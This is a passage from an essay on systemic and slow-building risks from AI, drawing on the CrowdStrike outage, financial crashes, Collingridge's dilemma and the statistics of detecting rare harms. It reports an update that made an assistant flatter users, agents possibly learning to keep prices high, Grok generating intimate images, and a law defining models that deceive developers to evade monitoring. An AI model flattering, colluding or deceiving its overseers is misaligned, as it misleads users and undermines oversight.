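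The CrowdStrike outage was also largely reversible. The update had crashed the computers without destroying their data, CrowdStrike knew what a working machine looked like, and the same repair worked on almost all of them. Hospitals could use paper in the meantime because their staff still knew how. These conditions have nothing to do with how far a failure spreads, so a local failure can be permanent even when a systemic one is easy to undo.

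The financial losses took longer to settle. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that two years later the airline was suing one of its insurers over a $5 million share of its losses, and that seven other insurers had paid.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these rules, with a waiting period at each stage. If the company had stopped after a first stage containing 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged rollouts work well against faults that appear within minutes, but less well against slow side effects. For example, OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, so the trial did not prevent the wider release.

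### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone has understood it.

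Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Perrow argued that adding safety devices may not help, because each one creates more ways for faults to interact. He also doubted that an organisation could meet the conflicting demands of complexity, which calls for people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, and tight coupling, which calls for strict central procedures.

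Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Carriers seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. Senior officers made the decisions in routine operations, but in dangerous moments whoever knew most decided, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews also trained constantly, kept backups and reported small errors.

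But a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. A plant with a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year has a 96% chance of running for 40 years without one. The researchers had also chosen organisations already known for reliability. Few companies have a navy's budget or its opportunities to rehearse. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which seemed a strong case for high reliability, and found a series of alarming near misses. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

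The CrowdStrike outage supports both sides in part. Several flaws that were harmless separately combined to crash the machines, and the product that failed was a safety device, much as Perrow would have predicted. But the missing precautions were ordinary. Programmers have checked the length of lists for decades, and staged rollouts were already common. A more careful company could have prevented this accident, though perhaps not every accident of its type.

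Helbing's *Globally networked risks and how to respond* extends Perrow's concern from the single plant to global networks. It argues that as networks become more strongly connected, they can become unstable without an outside shock, even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best. If so, training better operators will not be enough. Helbing proposed redesigning the networks, for instance by adding breaking points that, like fuses, disconnect parts of the network before a failure can spread between them.

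The argument relies heavily on models, and Helbing's remedy would give up some of the benefits of strong connections. CrowdStrike delivered its rules to hospitals and airlines within minutes because attackers also move quickly. But the outage supports the idea that loosening a system's connections is easier than removing all its faults. A staged rollout would have contained this error even if nobody had known about it.

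AI assistants have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, to some extent. Each change in OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own, and the company released them all to its users in two days. The coupling is looser in one respect, because a flattering answer does nothing until somebody acts on it.

### When AI agents rely on each other

AI agents that trade, negotiate or pass work to one another could add new links through which failures spread. Most writing on the resulting systemic risks is still hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses two scenarios to identify such risks. In one, agents manage and trade electricity on a smart grid, where they might all buy or sell at once, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In the other, agents in a welfare system end up implicitly scoring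 citizens.

Darius and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and say that research on the subject is only beginning. Their scenarios draw on recent research and show what to look for, but they don't measure how often these things happen.

Simulations provide somewhat better evidence. Opinions converged in Qiu and colleagues' simulated population, and the groups of AI systems that revised stories lost diversity. These results show that agents can influence each other in the way a cascade requires, but agents in real companies may not do so, since they have access to outside information and usually work under human supervision.

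Observed cases tend to involve people or much simpler programs. Hacker and colleagues discuss how Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, produced non-consensual intimate images at scale. That harm came from combining a model with a platform and did not require agents to trigger one another. Trading programs have caused cascades, but most of these programs follow far narrower rules than a language model does.

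The branching model suggests measuring how many agents use each agent's output and how often they accept its errors. Suppose three other agents use each agent's output, and each accepts an error 30% of the time. Then *R* is 0.9, and an error reaches ten agents on average, including the first. If the acceptance rate rises to 33%, *R* rises to 0.99 and the average to 100.

Even a correct average can mislead if the agents share a model. Suppose 10% of errors fool every copy, while each agent accepts other errors only 22% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is still 30%. But *R* is about 0.67 for the ordinary errors, so they reach three agents on average and die out. For the errors that fool every copy, *R* is 3, and they keep spreading until they run out of agents. Adding another copy of the same model as a checker would not stop them. A different model without that weakness might, and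 so might a person who knew the subject.

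## Financial crises: how far the comparison holds

Finance has the best records of many separate decisions combining to cause a systemic failure. Regulators can often reconstruct the trades second by second, and economists have followed the damage for decades. In October 1987, August 2007, September 2008 and May 2010, firms followed formulas, programs or targets that made sense for each firm but caused harm when many firms followed them at once. The harm lasted less than an hour in May 2010 and many years after September 2008.

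### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses on shares. A pension fund that used it sold some of its shares whenever the market fell and bought them back when it rose. If the market kept falling, the fund would be mostly in cash before its losses grew too large. The formula accounted for the fund's losses but not for how the sales it triggered would affect prices, and it relied on someone always being willing to buy.

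The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, estimated in 1988 that such formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The market fell by about 10% in the three days before the weekend of 17 October. The formulas required at least $12 billion of sales in response, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that more sales were coming and tried to sell first. On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures, and the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

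Six billion dollars was only about 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. Gennotte and Leland's explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) is that other investors could not tell a sale made by formula from a sale by somebody with bad news, so they lowered their own estimates of what shares were worth. This explanation carries some weight because Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance.

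Portfolio insurance cannot fully explain the crash of October 1987. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month, and portfolio insurance was rare in most of them. It probably made the US crash faster and deeper without being the original cause.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised before trading opened on Tuesday to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow took until August 1989 to regain its earlier peak, but the US economy kept growing until 1990. One lasting change was that options that pay out when the market plunges became more expensive relative to other options, and they have remained so.

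### A prudent rule that harms everyone who shares it

A small example shows how selling shares can lead to more selling. A firm owns £100 million of shares, paid for with £80 million of debt and £20 million of its own capital. It limits its shareholdings to five times its capital. If share prices fall by 1%, it has £99 million of shares and £19 million of capital. Its limit is now £95 million, so it sells £4 million of shares and repays some debt. This is prudent, because a firm with less debt can survive a larger fall.

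Suppose every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. One firm's sale lowers it by 0.04%, which hardly matters. But if twenty firms follow the same rule, they sell £80 million, and the price falls by a further 0.8%. That triggers another £64 million of sales, which lower the price by 0.64%, and so on.

This is a fire sale, in which firms that have to sell push down the price of what they and others still own. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the general formula:

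total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

κ, the loop gain, is the further fall that each 1% fall causes. The sum has the same form as the average cascade in the branching model. The table assumes that each firm keeps selling £4 million of shares, valued at their original price, for every 1% fall.

| Firms sharing the rule | Loop gain κ | Total price fall | Capital each firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04% | 5% |
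| 10 | 0.40 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 5.0% | 23% |
| 22 | 0.88 | 8.3% | 36% |

If all twenty firms had ignored the rule, the price would have fallen by 1% and each would have lost 5% of its capital instead of 23%. But if only one firm ignored the rule, it would carry more debt into a falling market, and its lenders might not allow that. An inspector who checked them one at a time would find each firm following a sound rule.

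At 25 firms, κ reaches 1 and, under the formula, the fall never ends. In real markets, the fall is more limited. Kohli assumes, as much trading research does, that each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, which would slow the cascade as it grows. Bargain hunters may also start buying.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative funds use computer models to choose shares. Many buy shares predicted to do well and bet against shares predicted to do badly, so that their gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancel out. They aimed for the highest profit at a given level of risk, and estimated risk from past price movements. Those estimates left out how many other funds held the same positions, which nobody knew.

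In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds suffered extraordinary losses. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which bought the previous day's losing shares and bet against the winners. It lost 6.9% between Tuesday and Thursday, more than ten times its normal daily fluctuation. With the borrowing they thought typical, a fund would have lost over a quarter of its capital by Thursday, before the strategy gained 5.9% on Friday.

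Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold too. The rebound supports this account, since shares that fell on bad news about the companies would probably have stayed down. The S&P 500 ended the week higher than it began, so anyone watching only that index would have missed the episode.

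The strategy's popularity had made it more fragile. As more money went into the same trades, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. Funds that could hold their positions through the bad week recovered much of their loss within days, but those that sold on Thursday did not.

Similar positions held with borrowed money remain common. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes hedge funds pursuing similar strategies in the government bonds of many countries. Market intelligence suggests that their sales contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs that year. Other markets were little affected, so trouble in one market does not always spread to the others where funds share a strategy.

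### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators (the CFTC and the SEC) published their findings that September. At 2:32 pm, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

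Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

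*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of individual trading accounts. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded in much the same way as on other days. That behaviour, harmless in a calm market, made the fall worse when a very large seller appeared. The futures exchange disputed the emphasis on that seller's program, pointing out that it accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader working from a house in London with placing deceptive orders on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

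At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny, but by 3:00 pm most prices were back to sensible levels. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. People were still arguing about the causes years later.

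### The crisis of 2008

In the run-up to the 2008 crisis, several groups pursued their own financial targets, and no single formula guided them all. Mortgage lenders earned fees for making loans and passed most of the risk to others. Banks bundled the loans into securities, rating agencies earned fees for grading them, and investors sought the highest return available on assets with a top grade. Few of these targets adequately reflected the risk that house prices would fall across the United States at once.

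The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, a major rating agency, gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The Commission's majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, excessive borrowing and reckless risk-taking. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, so the majority's conclusions about blame are less certain than the Commission's figures.

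The crisis spread in several ways. Many institutions held similar mortgage securities and lost money together. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 hurt the firms it owed money to. Lenders didn't know which bank would fail next, so they stopped lending to almost all of them, and banks sold assets to raise cash, as in the example of the twenty firms. Ben Bernanke, who then ran the Federal Reserve, told the Commission that the expected losses on subprime mortgages (those to borrowers with poor credit) were too small to explain the scale of the crisis.

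The banks had also tried to protect themselves by diversifying. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), the Bank of England economist Andrew Haldane and the ecologist Robert May argued that diversification can make each bank safer but the whole system more fragile, because diversified banks become more alike.

Suppose two banks each have a book of loans that could lose any amount from £0 to £100 million, with all amounts equally likely and the two books' losses independent. A bank fails if it loses more than £90 million. With separate books, each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If the banks swap half their loans, they hold the same mixture, so they either both survive or both fail. Each bank's chance of failing drops from 10% to 2%, but the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%.

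Haldane and May recommended that regulators judge banks by how much risk they add to the whole system and require the most connected ones to hold larger safety buffers. They drew on simple network models and an analogy with food webs. They acknowledged the analogy's limits, one of which is that bankers, unlike animals, may take more risks if they expect a rescue.

### Why some of the damage lasted

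US share prices regained their 2007 peak in early 2013, but the number of jobs did not return to its earlier level until 2014. The Commission counted about four million families who had lost their homes by early 2011.

Such losses are typical of banking crises. Cerra and Saxena, in *Growth Dynamics* (2008), studied 190 countries and found that a banking crisis lowered output by about 7.5%, and that countries recovered hardly any of the loss over the next ten years. Reinhart and Rogoff, in *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), found that across 100 crises, income per person took eight years on average to return to its earlier level. Part of the measured loss may reflect the boom before each crisis, when output was higher than the country could sustain, rather than damage from the crisis itself.

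| Episode | How long prices took to recover | Who had borrowed heavily | Lasting damage outside the markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | About two years | Few of the main sellers | Little |
| August 2007, quantitative funds | Mostly days | The funds | Little |
| September 2008 | More than five years for shares | Banks and households | Years of lost output and jobs |
| May 2010 | Under an hour | Few of the main sellers | Almost none |

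Debt explains more of the pattern than speed or size, since the 1987 crash was both fast and large. Someone who owns shares outright can wait for the price to recover, but a bank that has borrowed against them may fail first. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor compared booms in 17 countries over about 140 years in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015) and found that those financed by borrowing led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Consistent with this, the collapse of technology shares after 2000 destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth, but the US recession that followed was mild.

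The flash crash also left the companies unchanged. Procter & Gamble could make soap as well at 3:00 pm as at 2:30, so buyers who looked at the business could see that its shares were cheap. In 2008, by contrast, many of the loans were bad. While banks tried to establish how bad, companies closed and people spent years out of work. Restoring the banks didn't bring those companies back or give people the experience they would have gained.

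An hour was too short for any of this to happen. The contrast supports intervening early and suggests that a sudden failure can be less harmful than a slow one if everything people need to recover is still there afterwards.

### How matters stood for AI in finance in 2026

Regulators worry that AI systems will repeat parts of these episodes. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis (Breeden, 2026). She raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where traders all move the same way.

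The Bank of England had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, and Seers (2026) reported Breeden's speech as a potential shift. Breeden said that those rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably could not approve every action. In April, the Bank had responded to a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened by saying that it was already running tests, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

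Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that he urged regulators to prioritise the safe release of advanced models, because autonomous systems could exploit security weaknesses and spread disruption across borders. His warning concerns cyberattacks more than herding.

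Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described two risks in a speech on 16 November, reported in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He said that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data might react to news in the same way, and that a flaw in those models could disrupt markets more widely. He also said that AI agents might detect that a bank was in trouble and move their owners' deposits before anyone could respond.

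Bank runs are already fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. But a run driven by agents would require a great many people to let software move their savings. According to Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make that unlikely any time soon.

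The European Central Bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, also said that month that if investors lost faith in AI companies, withdrawals could force funds to sell. The pressure would be worse for funds whose holdings were concentrated or bought with borrowed money. On 18 November the bank published a paper on the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026).

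In its November report, the Bank of England warns that AI agents are deepening the links between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. Its Financial Policy Committee considered what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These are warnings about what might happen. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used to trade autonomously. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. However, Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, none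 of which is a side effect of many agents making similar decisions.

### Do shared models cause market-wide selling?

Few AI agents trade on their own yet, so the evidence about herding comes mainly from simulations. Kohli, an independent researcher, built one in which AI advisers manage money for many clients. Each adviser checks its client's risk every day and occasionally forms a new view of the market. Some advisers sell when prices become more volatile, and some halve a client's investments after a 15% loss. The simulated market has 20 shares and draws on real US share returns from 1990 to 2022.

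When one company supplied about 80% of the advisers, their views were equivalent to only about two independent opinions, however many clients there were. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

In Kohli's simulation, this concentration did not make crashes worse. An adviser that buys one share usually sells another to pay for it. When many advisers buy the same shares, individual prices move too far, but little money leaves the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came mainly from the automatic risk rules, which reduced many clients' investments at the same time. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the advisers' selling lowered the index by at least 1.4% if AI advisers managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% if they managed 15%.

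Advisers with the same views caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this selling when they checked constantly and traded immediately as when they reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

Kohli then tested possible safeguards, with advisers managing 5% of the market.

| Safeguard | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No clear change |
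| More personalised advice | 6% more |
| Large random variations in the advisers' views | 12% more |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% less |
| A limit on the advisers' trading when it becomes unusually heavy | 35% less |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% less |
| The previous three together | 63% less |

The combined safeguards had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked well for rules that respond to volatility, while slowing the trades worked better for rules that respond to losses. As in the example of the twenty firms, each rule protects the client who uses it. Varying the rules keeps most of that protection and makes it less likely that everyone sells at once.

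Having several providers helped when one of them made a mistake, but not when they all made the same mistake. A false, pessimistic reading of the news lowered the market by about 1.05% when it came from the dominant provider, compared with 0.19% when it came from one of ten equal providers.

These results depend on a simplified market, in which the advisers follow rules and are not real language models, and no rival traders try to profit from their mistakes. Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The 2020 fall in share prices became 8.6 percentage points deeper, but the 2008 fall became 1.5 points shallower, because the advisers sold early and bought back before the bottom. The replay took the historical returns as given and had no banks that could fail, so it is weak evidence on whether AI would have made the 2008 banking crisis better or worse.

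Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a different conclusion about shared models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in a personal capacity. In their mathematical model, the risk from a shared foundation model remains however many agents use it, much as buying more houses in one town gives no protection against a flood. They recommend limiting dependence on any one model before problems occur.

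The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Kohli's main result concerns ordinary trading, in which the advisers work as designed, while Nagaraj and Lee are concerned with faults in the shared model. Kohli also found that concentration multiplied the damage when the shared model was faulty. A regulator worried about a 1987-style crash would start with the selling rules, and one worried about a faulty or hacked model would start with the number of providers.

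Nagaraj and Lee also prove that monitoring and repair can't reduce an irreversible harm, so only prevention works. The proof assumes that no reviewer can stop the irreversible action in time, and this already contains much of the conclusion. The assumption fits a payment that nobody can recall, but a bank can often delay a payment for a day. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real data for later work.

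Researchers who design AI traders have paid little attention to the controls that regulators already require on automated trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested such controls and found that none of the academic designs it rated included them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Markets have ways of limiting and repairing damage that don't exist for beliefs and skills. A share price is a public estimate that changes all day, and anyone who thinks it is too low can profit by buying. This is why the flash crash ended so quickly. If an assistant persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, no stranger can profit by correcting the mistake.

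Exchanges can also stop trading. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash, and these stopped trading four times in March 2020. But halts can prompt selling, and in January 2016 China suspended its new halt system within a week because traders were rushing to sell before the next halt. A company can similarly withdraw an assistant, but doing so doesn't change what its users already believe.

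As a lender of last resort, a central bank can create money within hours to lend to a sound bank that has run short of cash. Deposit insurance can prevent a run, because customers who know their money is safe have no reason to rush to withdraw it. No institution can replace lost skills as quickly. If hospital staff had forgotten how to keep paper records before the CrowdStrike outage, no one could have retrained them overnight.

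Financial losses are also fairly easy to count and assign. An exchange can cancel a trade, and a bankruptcy court can settle who bears a loss. School exams and professional tests measure some skills, but nobody records lost friendships or weakened judgement.

Some of these differences weaken the comparison. Fire sales depend on debt and on rules that force people to sell, but someone who receives bad advice is under no such pressure to act on it or pass it on. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Beliefs and skills therefore seem unlikely to collapse in an afternoon, so the flash crash is a poor model for how they might deteriorate. A slow decline also gives people more time to respond.

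The most lasting harm of the 2008 crisis was to people's jobs, homes and working lives, and rescuing the banks could only partly address it. Harm to beliefs and skills from autonomous optimisation would affect people's lives directly, without first passing through a market where someone could halt it. Prices don't guarantee an early warning either. Houses and mortgage securities had prices throughout the boom, and until 2007 most investors took those prices as a sign that all was well.

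## Detection: why effects may be noticed late

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because people noticed the flattery. The fourth step of the argument is that people notice many large-scale side effects much later, after they have built up. If so, a company that can correct every copy of a model at once may not do so for months or years.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom know about a technology's harmful effects while they can still easily change it. When the technology is new, they know too little to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

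Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, change had become difficult. Leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, followed a similar pattern.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from three premises:

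- People can try to control a technology either by predicting its effects early or by reacting to them as they appear.
- Early predictions are too unreliable to act on.
- Late reactions fail because the technology is entrenched. Other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing them too.

Croy objects that knowledge usually comes by degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of cars. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers knew before the GPT-4o update that sycophancy was a risk, but not how sycophantic the new version would be.

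The premise about entrenchment is only partly true of AI. A company can replace a model's weights in a day, far faster than a country could replace its cars, but users may resist the change. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He distrusted early predictions, so he recommended commitments that are easy to adjust. A decision is easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix.

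In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe practical measures such as keeping several technologies available, preferring options with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. A hospital that followed this advice might use two AI suppliers on short contracts and keep its staff practised in using paper records.

Flexibility costs money because small units lose economies of scale, and a company that pays for spare options may lose customers to one that doesn't. Croy adds that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, people had no means of monitoring air pollution and no idea what monitoring would cost. Croy proposes, more modestly, that developers always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. This seems right, and it requires only a rough idea of what might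 go wrong.

Even a mistake that is easy to correct will go uncorrected if nobody notices it, and some mistakes have effects that make them hard to notice. Collingridge's example was energy planners who expect demand to grow and build more power stations. Consumers then use the extra electricity, which makes the forecast look correct.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining why knowledge comes late. For a product with a billion users, part of the explanation is statistical.

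### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company runs an A/B test of an update, with one random group of users (an arm of the trial) on each version. With the old version, 0.10% of users come to some particular harm during the trial, and with the update 0.11% do. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (the trial's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (its significance level). The number of people it needs in each arm is

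*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The answer is about 1.6 million.

| Rate of harm after the update (0.10% before) | People needed in each arm | Extra people harmed among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 24,000 | 1,200,000 |
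| 0.12% | 430,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 120,000 |
| 0.101% | 160 million | 12,000 |

The number of people required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a harm half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A trial with 100,000 people in each arm would have about an 11% chance of detecting the rise to 0.11%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be almost no evidence that the update is safe, though a company eager to release it might treat the result as a reason to go ahead.

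Independent researchers can't run trials of this size. Velez and colleagues' persuasion experiment, with 3,160 people, was large by academic standards. Splitting that many people evenly between two versions would produce about 1.6 cases of the harm in one group and 1.7 in the other.

A company with 1.2 billion users could do it easily, since 1% of them is 12 million people. But if it checked 100 harms at the 5% level, it would expect about five false alarms from a harmless update. Dividing the significance level by 100 would largely prevent this, but would raise the number of users needed in each arm to about 3.9 million.

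Measurement errors matter more. Suppose a program that reads conversations finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Most of the cases it counts would then be false, and the company would need about 35 million people in each arm to detect the same rise.

Collecting more data also takes time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting early on limited information can sometimes prevent a harm that better-informed action would come too late to prevent.

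### What a larger test would still miss

Some effects appear only after a trial has ended. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how people respond to advertisements on Google's search pages. They showed groups of users different advertisements for a time and then showed everyone the same ones. The groups still clicked at different rates, which revealed what they had learned from the earlier advertisements. People who had seen poor advertisements had learned to ignore advertisements in general, an effect that a short test would have missed. Google used these findings when it halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

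Google could measure this habit because it produced clicks. If students who write every essay with an assistant are worse at planning an argument two years later, the evidence will be in their exam results rather than in the data of the company that made the assistant. By then, the company will have replaced the model several times.

A trial also assumes that the version one person uses doesn't affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a town apologise after 50% of their quarrels, and a company gives a flattering update to half the people. Those with the update now apologise after 40% of their quarrels. Because the rest receive fewer apologies, their own rate falls to 46%.

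The trial shows a difference of 6 percentage points between the two groups. But the untreated group's rate has already fallen by 4 points because of the influence of the people around it. If that influence doubles when everyone has the update, the town's rate will fall by 14 points to 36%, and the trial will have missed more than half of the effect.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. An assistant that writes better job applications may help people in a trial get interviews that would otherwise have gone to people outside it, and this advantage could disappear once every applicant has the assistant.

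The usual remedy is to give the update to whole towns and compare them with other towns. People in the same town resemble each other, so each one adds less information and the trial needs more people. If each town has 10,000 users and the correlation between any two of them is 0.001, the trial needs about 11 times as many people (1 + 9,999 × 0.001) as one that randomises individuals. Detecting the rise from 0.10% to 0.11% would then take about 18 million people in each arm, spread over 1,800 towns. Some interference would remain because social media and family ties cross town boundaries.

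Other effects go unnoticed because nobody measures them. A software company may count how much code its engineers finish with an AI assistant without checking whether they can still find a fault unaided. Even a large trial that measured only output would not show whether they had lost that skill. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in April 2025 partly because none of them measured it.

Measuring the right thing isn't always enough. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s one dominant expert's findings about lead resulted in a mistaken safety limit.

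### Staged release and holdout groups

Staged releases, like those CrowdStrike adopted after its outage, can catch obvious faults early, but a clean first stage does not rule out rare harms. If a harm appears in none of *n* people, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a stage with 10,000 people and no cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 360,000 people among 1.2 billion. A longer stage would catch slower effects, but it would also delay any improvements in the update.

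A long-term holdout group is a random set of users who stay on the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched. It can reveal delayed effects and small changes that add up over several updates. It can't easily show which update was responsible, though this may not matter for judging a product's overall effect.

To maintain a holdout, the company has to keep running an old model, and the people in the group miss improvements, possibly including safety fixes. Some will leave or use another company's assistant, which weakens the comparison. Interference also remains a problem, because the group's members live among people who have the new version.

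OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update mentions no long-term holdout. After the rollback, the company said it would explore letting volunteers try new models before launch. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users do, but they are unlikely to be representative.

No law covered here required staged access or holdout groups in 2026. The EU's code for the most advanced general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. It also commits its signatories to monitoring their models after release. Its eleven example methods for doing so include collecting user feedback and scanning public forums, but not holdout groups. The California and New York laws on advanced AI mention neither staged access nor holdout groups.

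### What companies had to report

The laws cover incident reporting in more detail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

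The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

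Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a *single incident*. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. Slow side effects therefore mostly fall outside the law, however large their total. If an assistant cost 300 million people three dollars each, as in Carlini's example, the loss would be close to $1 billion, but not from a single incident.

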